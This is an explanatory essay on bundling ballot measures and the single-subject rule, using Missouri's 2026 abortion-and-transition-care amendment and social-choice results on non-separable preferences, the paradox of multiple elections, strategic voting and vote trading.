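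Fitz-James also argued that judges should be stricter with legislators than with citizens who propose measures. The court found no basis for this in earlier decisions of the state's supreme court. The supreme court had used the generous test to uphold the 2024 amendment, which created the right, and the same test protected the proposal to remove it.

The court did rewrite the ballot summary of the package. The legislature's version did not mention that the amendment would repeal the right voters had approved a year earlier, and it implied that the amendment would allow abortions in emergencies for the first time. The official wording in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Measures* now begins with the repeal of the "2024 voter-approved Amendment". The new summary described what was in the package, but voters still could not choose between its parts.

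A poll by Saint Louis University and YouGov suggests why a drafter might have wanted to combine abortion and transition procedures for minors in one amendment. SLU (2026) surveyed 900 likely voters in February, nine months before the election. At least 67 per cent opposed allowing minors to have the procedures. Voters were much more evenly split on abortion, as 47 per cent agreed that it should be legal in the first 12 weeks and 43 per cent disagreed. They favoured the whole amendment by 47 to 40 per cent, with 12 per cent unsure.

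SLU also found that opinions on transition care predicted support for the amendment better than opinions on abortion did, after adjusting for party, age and other characteristics. Among the amendment's supporters, 74 per cent thought that abortion should be legal in cases of rape, which the amendment would have allowed only in the first 12 weeks. These figures are consistent with one part of the package attracting support for another, but they do not prove it, because the poll did not ask how people would vote on an amendment about abortion alone.

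The campaign for the amendment focused on its more popular part. EconoTimes' *Missouri Voters Defeat Measure Pairing Abortion Ban With Care Limits* (2026) cites an NPR report that many advertisements mentioned the ban on transition care but not abortion. Scott Fitzpatrick, the Republican state auditor, defended this by calling abortion "closer to a 50/50 issue" and transition procedures "probably more like an 80/20 issue".

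The package nevertheless failed on 3 November 2026. Support for abortion rights was stronger than in 2024 in all but 11 counties, according to preliminary results that Merchant (2026) mapped in *Three maps show how Missouri's support for abortion rights grew since last vote*.

A popular provision attracts fewer votes to a measure if voters have it without the measure. Missouri law already banned transition care for minors, though Rosenbaum (2026) noted in *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* that the law was due to expire the following year. Even a voter who strongly supported that ban therefore had only a modest stake in the amendment, since the ban would not end immediately if the amendment failed, and the legislature could renew it. A voter who cared about abortion rights had more at stake, because passage would have ended those rights at once.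 An "80/20" split in opinion does not show how much each side stood to gain or lose.

Other explanations are possible. EconoTimes reports that the committee opposing the amendment raised more than $26 million in large donations, compared with about $6.7 million for the campaign in favour. Opinion on abortion may also have shifted between February and November. Without a separate vote on each part, we can't tell whether adding the ban on transition care narrowed the defeat, widened it or made no difference.

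### Can judges ask whether opinions are separable?

Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert proposed a test closer to voting theory in *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010). A court would ask whether most voters' preferences on two provisions are separable, rather than whether the provisions share a topic. If the preferences are separable, the provisions are separate subjects and need separate votes; otherwise, they may share a ballot item.

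The test would keep extra police officers and the tax to pay for them in one ballot question if most voters wanted one only with the other. It would probably have split Missouri's amendment, since most people can form a view on transition care without knowing the state's abortion law. It would also have split the library, sports hall and park, which a court might otherwise accept as one subject. The test therefore splits the kind of package that can pass even when a majority opposes each part.

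Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka objected, in a reply to Cooter and Gilbert, that judges would have difficulty applying the test. Judges rarely have evidence of whether voters' opinions are separable, and if they have to guess, they may rely on how the provisions seem to them. The test also doesn't determine which list to use when preferences are separable in more than one way, as with buses and parks. It works best for yes-or-no provisions that voters can clearly tell apart.

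Matsusaka and Hasen suspected that a vague rule lets judges block measures they dislike. In *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), they compared appellate judges' votes in single-subject cases in several states with the judges' party affiliations. Judges were more likely to uphold measures that fitted their party's politics. The difference was larger in states whose courts enforced the rule aggressively.

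Party affiliation is only a rough guide to a judge's opinion of a particular measure, and a pattern across many cases does not show that politics decided any one of them. But the difference between states is what we would expect if the vagueness of "subject" were the cause. A judge's own opinion has little effect on the result when courts uphold nearly everything. When courts examine measures closely, judges must choose how broadly to define the subject, and they may favor the definition that leads to the result they prefer. Strict enforcement therefore shifts some power from drafters to judges.

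### Rules that name the parts

Legislators can reduce this problem by listing what drafters must separate. Texas did so for school bonds, which districts use to borrow money for buildings and equipment. Since September 2019, a district has had to use a separate proposition for a stadium with more than 1,000 seats, a swimming facility, a performing arts centre, teacher housing or most kinds of technology. Before that, a district could put a stadium and new classrooms in one proposition, so parents who wanted the classrooms had to vote for the stadium too.

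A court can enforce this rule by counting seats, without deciding what a subject is. The rule still reflects a judgement about which projects deserve suspicion. For example, a district can combine a popular new school with an unpopular administrative building in one measure, because neither is on the list.

The Texas legislature also required every school bond proposition to carry the statement "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE" in 2019, which makes it difficult to measure the separate-vote rule's effect by comparing how often bonds passed before and after that year. Any fall in support for stadiums could come from the separate vote, the warning or both. A fairer test would compare stadiums with classrooms, since both carry the warning but only stadiums lost the chance to share a proposition with more popular projects. This comparison would still have to account for the possibility that districts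 stopped proposing stadiums they expected voters to reject.

Oregon provides a more direct comparison, because voters there decided on a package and later on its parts. After the state's supreme court struck down the victims' rights package, the legislature put seven separate measures based on it on the November 1999 ballot. Voters approved four and rejected the other three, which were proposals to let prosecutors insist on a jury trial, to allow murder convictions by an 11–1 jury vote, and to narrow the immunity of people whom the state forces to testify.

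This is what we would expect if popular rights for victims had helped pass less popular changes to criminal trials. The comparison is inexact because turnout was much lower in 1999, three years had passed, and the legislature had rewritten the text. Still, it fills a gap in Kadane's evidence on constitutional revisions, where the states that voted on packages never voted on the parts separately.

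### The cost of a longer ballot

Splitting packages makes ballots longer, and tired voters may skip questions or vote no to be safe. This effect is hard to measure by comparing long ballots with short ones, because the measures on them also differ. A measure near the bottom may do badly because of its position or because it was already unpopular.

Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson studied how earlier decisions on a ballot affect later ones in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (2016). In San Diego County, California, voters in different places see the same statewide question after different numbers of local contests, so differences in their answers can show the effect of the earlier decisions. Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain. They also relied more on shortcuts, such as voting for the first candidate listed or keeping the status quo by voting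 no on a proposition.

Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that, without this fatigue, abstentions would have been 8 per cent lower, and 6 per cent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. The second figure is large because many propositions are close, so a small increase in "no" votes can defeat them.

Matsusaka's *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections* (2016), by contrast, found no advantage for measures at the top of the ballot over those at the bottom, using propositions from California between 1958 and 2014 and from Texas between 1986 and 2015. But approval was lower when the ballot had more propositions. Fatigue could explain this if a long ballot puts voters off before they start. Longer ballots may also contain weaker proposals, in which case splitting a popular package would not necessarily reduce its support.

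If extra questions produce extra "no" votes, separate votes favor the status quo. A drafter who wants to defeat a set of narrowly popular measures could benefit from listing each one separately, even when opinions are separable and everyone votes sincerely on the questions they answer. Abstention can also change results, because voters who finish a long ballot may have different opinions from those who stop early.

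The size of this drawback depends on how finely a rule divides a package. A separate question on transition care would have added one line to Missouri's ballot, while a separate vote on each of the amendment's 11 subsections would have added ten. The evidence on fatigue is a much stronger objection to adding ten lines than to adding one.

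## Separate votes on issues that depend on each other

The case for giving each issue its own vote depends heavily on voters having separable preferences. Preferences are *non-separable* when a voter's opinion on one issue depends on how another is decided. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives two examples. One voter wants longer prison sentences and new prisons to hold the extra inmates, but would rather keep sentences as they are if the state doesn't build the prisons. For this voter, the two issues are *complements*. Another voter likes two bond issues about equally but fears that passing both would damage the state's credit rating. This voter wants exactly one bond to pass, so the bonds are *substitutes*.

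The second voter wants the other bond to fail if the first passes, and to pass if the first fails. When both votes take place on the same day, the voter has to guess what will happen to the first. Sincere voting, in the sense of voting yes on whatever one wants to pass, then has no clear meaning, so in this setting the term usually means voting for each part of one's favourite combination.

### A result that nobody voted for

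Suppose three voters each vote yes (Y) or no (N) on the library, the sports hall and the park, with their votes listed in that order. Voter 1 wants the library and the sports hall and votes YYN. Voter 2 wants the library and the park and votes YNY. Voter 3 wants the sports hall and the park and votes NYY. Each project passes by 2 to 1, so the result is YYY, although nobody voted for that combination.

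If preferences are separable and all stakes are equal, this result is fairly good. Each voter gets two projects they want and one they don't, and only their favourite combination would be better for them. But suppose building all three projects would bankrupt the town. All three voters may then rank YYY last, below building nothing.

Any one of the voters could have prevented the town from building all three projects. If voter 1 had opposed the library, the town would have built only the sports hall and the park. But if voter 2 had also opposed the park and voter 3 had opposed the sports hall, each project would have received one vote and the town would have built nothing.

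Limited budgets are a common reason for issues to depend on each other. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, model voters who care about the total cost of the measures that pass, and find that their preferences are non-separable in all but the most extreme cases. They also show that if every combination of measures has a different cost, there is always a combination that no other would beat. Separate votes may still fail to select that combination.

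### The paradox of multiple elections

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) gave its name to results like YYY in the town. The paradox occurs when the winning combination receives the fewest votes of all possible combinations, or ties for the fewest. Unlike Ostrogorski's paradox, which concerns what a majority would prefer, it depends only on how many ballots match the result.

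In an earlier version of the paper, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker work out when all three of three issues pass. They pair each ballot with its opposite and count the difference:

- n₀ is the number of YYY ballots minus the number of NNN ballots.
- n₁ is YYN minus NNY.
- n₂ is YNY minus NYN.
- n₃ is NYY minus YNN.

All three issues pass exactly when

n₀ + n₁ + n₂ + n₃ > 2 × (the largest of n₁, n₂ and n₃).

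The third issue shows why. Voters who submit YYN oppose it and those who submit NNY support it, so its lead is n₀ − n₁ + n₂ + n₃. That lead is positive when the sum of all four differences is more than twice n₁. The same argument applies to the other two issues.

For the paradox, YYY must also have the fewest ballots, so n₀ can't be above zero. The winning margins must then come from people who want two of the three issues, spread fairly evenly over the three possible pairs. In the town, the four differences are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their sum is 3, which is more than twice the largest difference, 2. If three people had submitted YYN instead of one, the sum would be 5, less than twice the largest difference, 6, and the park would have failed by 2 to 3.

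When people vote separately on two issues and nobody abstains, the winning combination can't be the one the fewest voters chose, but it can rank third in support out of the four. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Another 36 per cent supported only the trade agreement, and 32 per cent supported only the budget.

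With four issues, the most common ballot can be the exact opposite of the result. In an example with 11 voters, eight each want three of the four issues to pass, with a different two of them opposing each issue, and the other three voters want none to pass. Every issue passes by 6 to 5, even though nobody votes for all four and "none" receives more votes than any other combination. Yet eight of the 11 voters get their way on three issues, so they have little to complain about if their preferences are separable. Brams and colleagues stress that the paradox doesn't show that most voters would prefer a different combination.

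The Condorcet paradox can be seen as a special case of separate votes on issues that depend on each other. Suppose voters are asked whether a is better than b, whether b is better than c, and whether c is better than a. Nobody with a consistent ranking would answer yes to all three, but a majority may answer yes to each.

### Twenty-eight propositions in Los Angeles

On 6 November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues used images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions passed. None of the voters who cast these ballots was on the county's winning side on all 28.

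This meets the definition of the paradox, but it shows very little about what voters wanted. There are 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, far more than there were voters, so more than 99 per cent of the combinations had to go unused. The two most common ballots were the one left entirely blank (1.75 per cent) and the one marked "no" on every proposition (1.72 per cent).

Three environmental propositions are more informative, because they have only eight combinations. Proposition 130 restricted logging and funded the purchase of redwood forests, Proposition 148 funded water projects, and Proposition 149 funded parks and recreation. In Los Angeles County, the forest and park measures passed and the water measure failed by 43.8 to 42.2 per cent, so the result was YNY. The table shows how many of the nearly 1.7 million voters chose each combination.

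| Forests, water, parks | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| YYY | 25.8% |
| NNN | 25.3% |
| YNN | 7.8% |
| NYY | 7.7% |
| **YNY (the result)** | **5.9%** |
| NYN | 3.8% |
| NNY | 3.3% |
| YYN | 3.0% |
| Abstained on at least one | 17.6% |

Brams and colleagues call YNY a dubious compromise and suggest that YYY would have been more acceptable. The ballots can't confirm this because they don't show how people ranked the other combinations. If everyone's preferences were separable, YNY would beat YYY in a direct vote, because more voters opposed the water measure than supported it. The criticism of YNY therefore holds only if many voters linked the three measures. But Brams and colleagues suspect that most people who voted for all three or against all three had largely independent opinions on them.

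### Results that every alternative would beat

A *Condorcet loser* is a set of decisions that every other set would beat in a direct majority vote. With separable preferences, separate votes can't select one, because the issue-by-issue majority beats any set that differs from it on a single issue. Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that this is no longer guaranteed when some voters have non-separable preferences. Separate votes may then miss a Condorcet winner, select a Condorcet loser, or even select a result that every voter ranks last, as in the town that can afford only two projects. They also report a real example of such a failure from an internet vote.

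### Voting as if one's vote were decisive

Voters might try to avoid bad results by considering the other issues when they vote on each one. Ahn and Oliveros (2010) study this in *Combinatorial Voting*. In their model, each voter knows how much they value every combination of outcomes, but knows only how likely other voters are to hold various preferences.

A vote on the library matters only if the other voters are evenly split on it. A strategic voter should therefore consider how the sports hall vote would probably go *in that case*, which may be very different from how it will probably go overall. Ahn and Oliveros compare this to a problem in auctions, where someone who wants two items only as a pair but has to bid for them separately risks winning only one. They call the voter's version a political exposure problem.

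Their main example has 1,001 voters. Each voter has a 98 per cent chance of wanting both the library and the sports hall, a 1 per cent chance of wanting neither, and a 1 per cent chance of wanting only the library. A voter who wants both buildings values getting both at 1, getting neither at 0.1, and getting either one alone at 0.

Suppose everyone else votes for their favourite combination. Both buildings will almost certainly pass by a huge margin, but a voter who wants both should still vote no on the library. That vote matters only if the other 1,000 voters split 500 to 500. Only people who want neither building vote against the library, so all 500 opponents must want neither. About five of the 500 supporters will want only the library, so the sports hall has about 495 supporters and 505 opponents, and fails. In that case, a yes vote would almost certainly give the voter the library alone,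 worth 0, while a no vote would leave the town with neither building, worth 0.1.

Everyone who wants both buildings can reason in this way, so it is not an equilibrium for all voters to vote for their favourite combination. In an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only their own vote. Ahn and Oliveros show that in the only reasonable equilibrium of a large election, the voters who want both buildings vote against both. The town builds nothing, although about 98 per cent of its voters want both. If getting neither building were worth 0 to these voters instead of 0.1, they would have no reason to vote against either one, and both would pass.

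This argument depends on what voters would do in an event that almost never happens, in which a group that is normally 1 per cent of the electorate makes up half of it. Few real voters are likely to reason this way, and if they backed their favourite combination instead, the town would get both buildings. Ahn and Oliveros accept that less sophisticated voters could produce different results. But their example shows that strategic voting can make the outcome worse.

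### What happens in large elections

Ahn and Oliveros prove that if voters could have any possible set of values, voting for one's favourite combination is never an equilibrium, whatever the number of issues. A voter's best ballot depends on how much they stand to gain or lose in each situation, which can't be worked out from their favourite combination alone.

Their other main results are about large elections on two issues. With separable preferences, such elections are predictable unless opinion is almost exactly balanced. With non-separable preferences, the result can remain uncertain however many people vote, even if everyone knows how common each set of preferences is. This happens when voters fall into four groups of nearly equal size with the following rankings.

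| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Library only | Neither | Hall only |
| 2 | Library only | Neither | Hall only | Both |
| 3 | Neither | Hall only | Both | Library only |
| 4 | Hall only | Both | Library only | Neither |

If voters were sure that the library would pass, about three-quarters of them would want the sports hall too. But if they were sure that the hall would pass, about three-quarters would want the library to fail. Without the library, most would oppose the hall, and without the hall, most would want the library. Whichever pair of results voters confidently expected, most would want to change one of them, so there can be an equilibrium only if both results remain in doubt.

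A large election can also fail to select a Condorcet winner, as happened when about 98 per cent of voters wanted both buildings. Ahn and Oliveros show that this cannot happen if two conditions hold. Voters must all see the two issues as complements or all see them as substitutes, and the majority's opinion on each issue must not depend on the outcome of the other. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because most voters want the library with the sports hall but not without it.

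Strategic voting offers some protection against the worst result. Apart from exact ties, a Condorcet loser can't be certain to win a large election on two issues, though it may still have some chance.

### Voting on whole combinations

The most direct remedy is to let people vote on combinations. If the town that could afford only two projects listed all eight combinations on its ballot, nobody would choose YYY. But each added issue doubles the list, so a ballot with ten issues would have 1,024 combinations.

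The result also depends on how the group counts the votes. If each person votes for one combination and the most popular wins, YYY would have won on the three environmental measures with about a quarter of the vote, narrowly ahead of NNN. Brams and colleagues prefer two methods that collect more information from voters. Under approval voting, people can vote for as many combinations as they like, so someone who wanted any two of the three environmental measures could vote for all three pairs. Under the Borda count, people rank the combinations, and each combination earns points according to its rank. Brams and colleagues think ranking more than eight combinations would probably be too demanding.

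If each person has only one vote, strategic voters also have to coordinate. Ahn and Oliveros note that when there is a Condorcet winner, a large election of this kind always has an equilibrium that selects it. But there are other equilibria in which everyone votes for one of two worse combinations because they expect everyone else to do so.

### Grouping only the issues that depend on each other

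A shorter ballot could combine only related issues. Brams and colleagues suggest dividing the 28 California propositions into about ten groups of two or three. Voters would choose among four to eight combinations in each group, for a total of about 60 to 90 options.

Someone would have to decide which issues belong together, and would face the same lack of evidence as a judge applying Cooter and Gilbert's test. Voting records are a poor guide because opinions on different issues can be correlated and still be separable. Brams and colleagues chose the three environmental propositions partly because people tended to vote the same way on all of them. But a keen environmentalist may support all three and still want each to pass whatever happens to the others.

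Putting related issues into a single yes-or-no item is simpler, but it only suits issues that most voters want to pass or fail together. If most people want extra police officers only with a tax to pay for them, combining the two removes options that few people want. But if someone wants exactly one of two bonds, combining them leaves only both or neither, the two options that person likes least.

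Non-separable preferences also give drafters a reason to add issues. Ahn and Oliveros point out that someone could weaken an existing measure by putting a substitute for it on the same ballot. Lacy and Niou (2013), in *Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections*, analyse a similar move by election candidates. In their model, one candidate leads because of a more popular position on the only issue, and neither candidate can change position on it. The trailing candidate can then raise a second issue. If all voters have separable preferences, the leader can stay ahead by copying the trailing candidate's position on the new issue. If some voters have non-separable preferences, the trailing candidate may be able to find a position that the leader can't beat.

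### Voting in sequence

A group can also decide the issues one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. If the three voters support the projects they want until the money runs out, the library passes, then the sports hall passes, and then everyone votes against the park. All three prefer this to building everything. However, the town drops whichever project comes last, so whoever sets the order can choose which project that is.

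Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence prevents a group from choosing a Condorcet loser or a result that everyone ranks last. By the final vote, only two complete outcomes are still possible, so the winner must beat at least one other outcome. Vote trading gives the same protection. Lacy and Niou argue that sequential voting and vote trading are easier in legislatures than in referendums. A legislature can hold ten votes in an afternoon, while a state might need ten election days to vote on ten issues in sequence. Lacy and Niou therefore argue that referendums lower the quality of participation, even though they involve more people in decisions.

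However, beating one alternative is a low standard, and it isn't much higher when voters look ahead. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, assume that all voters know each other's preferences and can foresee how each decision will affect later ones. Each vote is then a choice between two final outcomes. With ten yes-or-no issues, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and the winner has to beat only ten of the others.

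Xia and colleagues prove that with ten issues and at least 201 voters, the winner can be an outcome that every voter ranks among the seven worst. In their construction, every voter prefers the same 969 other outcomes to the winner.

The result can't be any worse than this if there are no tied votes. For each of ten other outcomes, more than half of the voters prefer the winner. On average, voters therefore prefer the winner to more than five of those ten, so at least one voter prefers it to six or more and ranks it seventh from the bottom or higher.

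Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues show that with ten issues and at least 2,048 voters, voters can have preferences for which every possible order leads to the same outcome, one that every voter ranks among the 12 worst.

Restricting the voters' preferences can help, depending on the restriction:

- If each voter's opinion on an issue depends only on issues that come earlier in the order, the worst case is almost as bad. With ten issues and enough voters, everyone may rank the winner among the ten worst outcomes.
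- If preferences are separable, at least one voter must rank the winner 32nd from the bottom or higher, but everyone may still place it among the 64 worst. Separate votes at the same time would give the same result, so they too can leave everyone dissatisfied.
- If every voter cares most about the first issue, then the second, and so on, at least half of the voters rank the winner in the top half.

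Xia and colleagues constructed these preferences to produce bad results, and their theorems don't show how often similar preferences occur. Some voting methods also avoid this weakness. If voters honestly rank all 1,024 outcomes, the Borda count always selects one that at least one voter ranks in the top half. But one reason to vote on issues in sequence is that ranking so many outcomes is burdensome.

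### How common are non-separable preferences?

There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes of two issues without ties, and only eight of them are separable. With three issues, 384 of the 40,320 rankings are separable, or less than 1 per cent. Brams and colleagues use these counts to suggest that dependence is a serious problem, but they acknowledge that real voters are not equally likely to hold every ranking. A voter who simply wants less public spending, for example, has separable preferences on any number of spending measures.

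Surveys provide better evidence. In a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio, Lacy's *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001) found that much of the public had non-separable preferences on many issues. According to Wikisum's *Lacy*, an anonymous set of student notes on that paper, about 40 per cent of people wanted Republicans to control Congress and 23 per cent wanted Democrats to, whoever was president. Another 18 per cent wanted the president and Congress to come from different parties, and 19 per cent wanted them to come from the same one. If these second-hand figures are right, 37 per cent had a preference about Congress that depended on the presidency.

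Such preferences can also explain why the order of survey questions affects people's answers. Someone who has just answered a question about one issue may have a particular outcome on that issue in mind when answering the next. In *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001), Lacy reports two survey experiments in which non-separable preferences explained these order effects, while political knowledge, party loyalty and ideology did not.

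In a 2004 national survey, Lacy and Niou asked Americans about 12 election issues, pairing each with one other. For example, respondents said how much they wanted taxes to rise or fall. Later they answered the same question twice more, first supposing that the government cut education spending by 25 per cent and then that it increased this spending by 25 per cent. If their answers depended on education spending, their preferences were non-separable. Lacy and Niou conclude that a substantial portion of voters have such preferences on a variety of issues.

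The survey offered seven answers, from a 50 per cent tax cut to a 50 per cent increase, so it could detect links between issues that were too weak to change a yes-or-no vote. For example, a person might want a 10 per cent tax increase if education spending falls and a 25 per cent increase if it rises. That person would support a 10 per cent increase in either case. Some people may also have changed their answers by chance. The share of voters who face a dilemma on a ballot is therefore probably smaller than the share whose answers changed.

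Studies of voting for candidates also find links between broad policy areas. *Vote Choice and the Nonseparability of Economic and Social Issues* (2020) uses surveys from American presidential elections between 1996 and 2016. It finds that economic and social issues act as substitutes, so a candidate who is too liberal for a voter on social issues can make up for it by being more conservative on economic ones. *Multidimensional spatial voting with non separable preferences* also finds dependence between economic and socio-cultural issues in three sets of voting data. But people choosing between candidates can act on these links by comparing complete platforms, which they can't do when voting on separate ballot items.

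## Strength of preference: compromises that bundles allow and separate votes prevent

Even when preferences are separable, separate votes don't measure how much people care. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 from a measure and 40 would each lose 5. The measure passes by 60 to 40 and leaves the group worse off by 140. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) called this a serious defect of majority rule and argued that *logrolling*, trading support on one issue for support on another, could help correct it. They also used the term *implicit logrolling* for packages of policies, which can have the same effect without explicit promises between voters.

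### The case for a package

The main argument for bundling has five steps:

1. People care more about some issues than others.
2. Separate votes give mild and strong preferences the same weight, so a minority that cares intensely loses to a majority that hardly cares.
3. Different minorities care intensely about different issues, so each can give way on something that matters little to it.
4. A package makes this exchange binding, because its parts pass or fail together.
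5. A package can therefore leave both minorities better off than separate votes would.

A package also makes it unnecessary to ask voters how strongly they feel, which would tempt them to exaggerate. Anyone who votes sincerely for a package shows that the parts they like matter more to them than the parts they dislike. This argument for bundling is weaker when a minority has nothing to offer that the majority needs. It also doesn't account for people outside the deal.

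### Two parties and two bills

The argument works best when there are no outsiders. Suppose a legislature has two parties with 50 members each, and each party has its own bill. Every member gains 10 if their own party's bill passes and loses 1 if the other party's bill passes. A tie defeats a bill.

| What passes | Each member of party 1 | Each member of party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bill | 0 | 0 |
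| Party 1's bill | +10 | −1 |
| Party 2's bill | −1 | +10 |
| Both bills | +9 | +9 |

In separate votes, both bills fail by 50 to 50. A combined bill passes unanimously and leaves everyone better off by 9.

However, each party would still rather pass its own bill alone, gaining 10 instead of 9. Either party might therefore block the combined bill, hoping to pass its own in exchange for a smaller concession. Hostility between the parties makes a deal even harder. If a party's supporters see a vote for the other side's bill as a betrayal, its members lose more than 1 from that bill. If they lose more than 10, they are better off with neither bill than with both.

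The deal also depends on the parties needing each other's votes. If one member of party 2 joins party 1, party 1 can pass its own bill and defeat the other by 51 to 49, so it has no reason to accept a package. Party 2's bill then fails, although 49 people would gain 10 each from it and the other 51 would lose only 1 each. Bundling therefore does little for a minority when a united majority can win without its votes.

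A drafter could also cancel most of the gain from the compromise. If the drafter added an unrelated provision that made every member worse off by 8, the combined bill would still pass unanimously, but each member would gain only 1.

### When other people bear the cost

In the three-voter town, the bundle passes for any c below 3, whether it helps or harms the group as a whole, because A and B can ignore C's losses. It would still pass if C lost 100 on each project.

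Buchanan and Tullock recognised this problem. In their main example, 100 farmers share the cost of repairing local roads, each of which serves only four or five of them. The farmers repair none of the roads if they vote on each one without making deals, but if they trade votes, they repair the roads and spend too much.

Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each. Every repair costs each of the 100 farmers 1 in tax, and each farmer values the repair of their own road at 15. The farmers on one road can get a majority by agreeing with those on ten other roads to support each other's repairs. These 11 repairs cost each farmer 11, so the deal is worthwhile for them. But the farmers on the other nine roads make similar deals, so all 20 roads get repaired and each farmer pays 20 for a benefit of 15. Leaving their deals would make the farmers on any one road even worse off, because they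 would lose a repair worth 15 and save at most 11 in tax.

If each repair were worth 25 to each farmer on the road, the same deals would leave everyone better off by 5. In a single vote on all 20 repairs, the farmers would unanimously accept the package at 25 and unanimously reject it at 15. But a drafter could propose repairing just 11 roads. That package would pass by 55 to 45 in both cases, with 45 farmers paying for roads they don't use.

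Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that requiring a larger majority would reduce the overspending. If a repair needed 80 votes, each deal would have to cover 16 roads and would cost a farmer more than the 15 he gained. But larger deals take more effort to negotiate. They therefore gave logrolling only qualified support, because it gives weight to strong preferences, but under majority rule the people who make a deal can ignore its cost to almost half of the group.

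### The paradox of vote trading

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that a series of trades can leave everyone worse off, even though each trade benefits both voters who make it. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, work through Riker and Brams's example, which has three voters and six issues.

| Voter | P | Q | R | S | T | U | Total if all pass |
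|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Without trading, every issue passes by 2 to 1 and each voter gains 2. But voter 2 cares more about defeating Q than passing P, while voter 3 cares more about defeating P than passing Q. Voter 2 therefore agrees to vote against P in exchange for voter 3 voting against Q, and both issues fail. Each trader gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. Voter 1, who wanted both issues to pass, loses 6.

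Voter 1 then makes a similar trade with voter 2, and another with voter 3.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade on P and Q | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade on R and S | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade on T and U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three trades all six issues have failed, and everyone has lost the 2 they started with.

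The conclusion depends on the numbers. If voters lose 6 instead of 4 on the issues they dislike, they still have the same reasons to make these trades. But each voter would lose 2 without trading, so the three trades leave everyone better off. As with the bundle in the town, the trades happen whether they help or harm the group.

Riker and Brams concluded that occasional vote trading is probably beneficial, and that the danger comes when everyone trades systematically. Their example gives little support to the first claim, because even a single trade lowers the total by 2.

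The three voters could avoid the loss by agreeing to cancel all their trades, or by voting on the six issues as one package, which would pass unanimously. *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) describes earlier experiments by McKelvey and Ordeshook in which small committees made the kinds of trades that Riker and Brams predicted. When the rules let traders cancel their agreements, committees eventually moved away from results that were worse for everyone. Some committees unanimously cancelled all the trades, while in others a majority imposed the result it preferred.

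A majority could do the same in Riker and Brams's example. If voters 2 and 3 follow their first trade with another on R and U, they each gain 5 in total and voter 1 loses 8. Casella and Macé note that no further trade could then benefit all its participants, so the result is stable.

### How often do trades help?

Vote trading does not always lead a group to the Condorcet winner when there is one, or prevent cycles when there is not, although Tullock claimed it would do both. With separable preferences, the only possible Condorcet winner is the result of majority votes on each issue, which a group already gets without trading. Casella and Macé report that if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always reaches a point where trading stops, but it may stop at a different result even when a Condorcet winner exists. In one model of voters who look ahead, trading can never end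 at the Condorcet winner.

*Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones 2024) estimates how often a trade benefits the whole group. In its model, two members of a committee of 11 may swap votes on two issues. They know how opinions are distributed in general, but not what any other member thinks.

About a quarter of vote trades have a positive expected value for the group when most voters are close to indifferent, but none do when most feel strongly. A trade can change the result on an issue only if the issue would otherwise be decided by one vote, such as 6 to 5 against. Apart from the two traders, the issue then has five opponents and four supporters. If their stakes are similar, four on each side cancel out, so the group gains on that issue only if the trader who gains a vote cares more than the partner and one other opponent combined. This is more likely when other people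 care little.

Jones also used American survey data on two issues, government action on inequality and the level of regulation, and found that about 38.5 per cent of trades benefited the group. Trading could still do more good than harm overall, because a few very helpful trades could outweigh many slightly harmful ones. Jones notes that the trades that help the group also help the traders most. The model may fit legislatures poorly, since their members often know what their colleagues want.

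Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient, and find more promise in schemes that give each person a budget of votes to spread over several issues.

### Do separate votes stop deals?

The two parties could still pass both bills separately. If just one member of each party voted for the other party's bill, both would pass 51 to 49. But separate votes make such a deal harder to enforce. Once the first bill has passed, the party that wanted it gains nothing in that session by supporting the second. The other party may expect this and refuse to support the first.

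Legislators who work together for years can overcome this problem. Suppose the parties face a similar pair of bills in each session. A party that breaks its promise gains 10 instead of 9 but may lose the other party's cooperation from then on. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-ten chance, after each session, that another will follow. Casella and Macé describe a model by Carrubba and Volden in which legislators likewise support each other's proposals because they fear losing support for their own.

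Such deals also require a way to check how people voted. According to *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016), recorded votes let legislators see whether a partner kept a bargain, but both partners want to keep the bargain secret. Evidence about real trades is therefore scarce. A rule that forces legislators to split a package may replace a compromise that the public can read with a secret trade.

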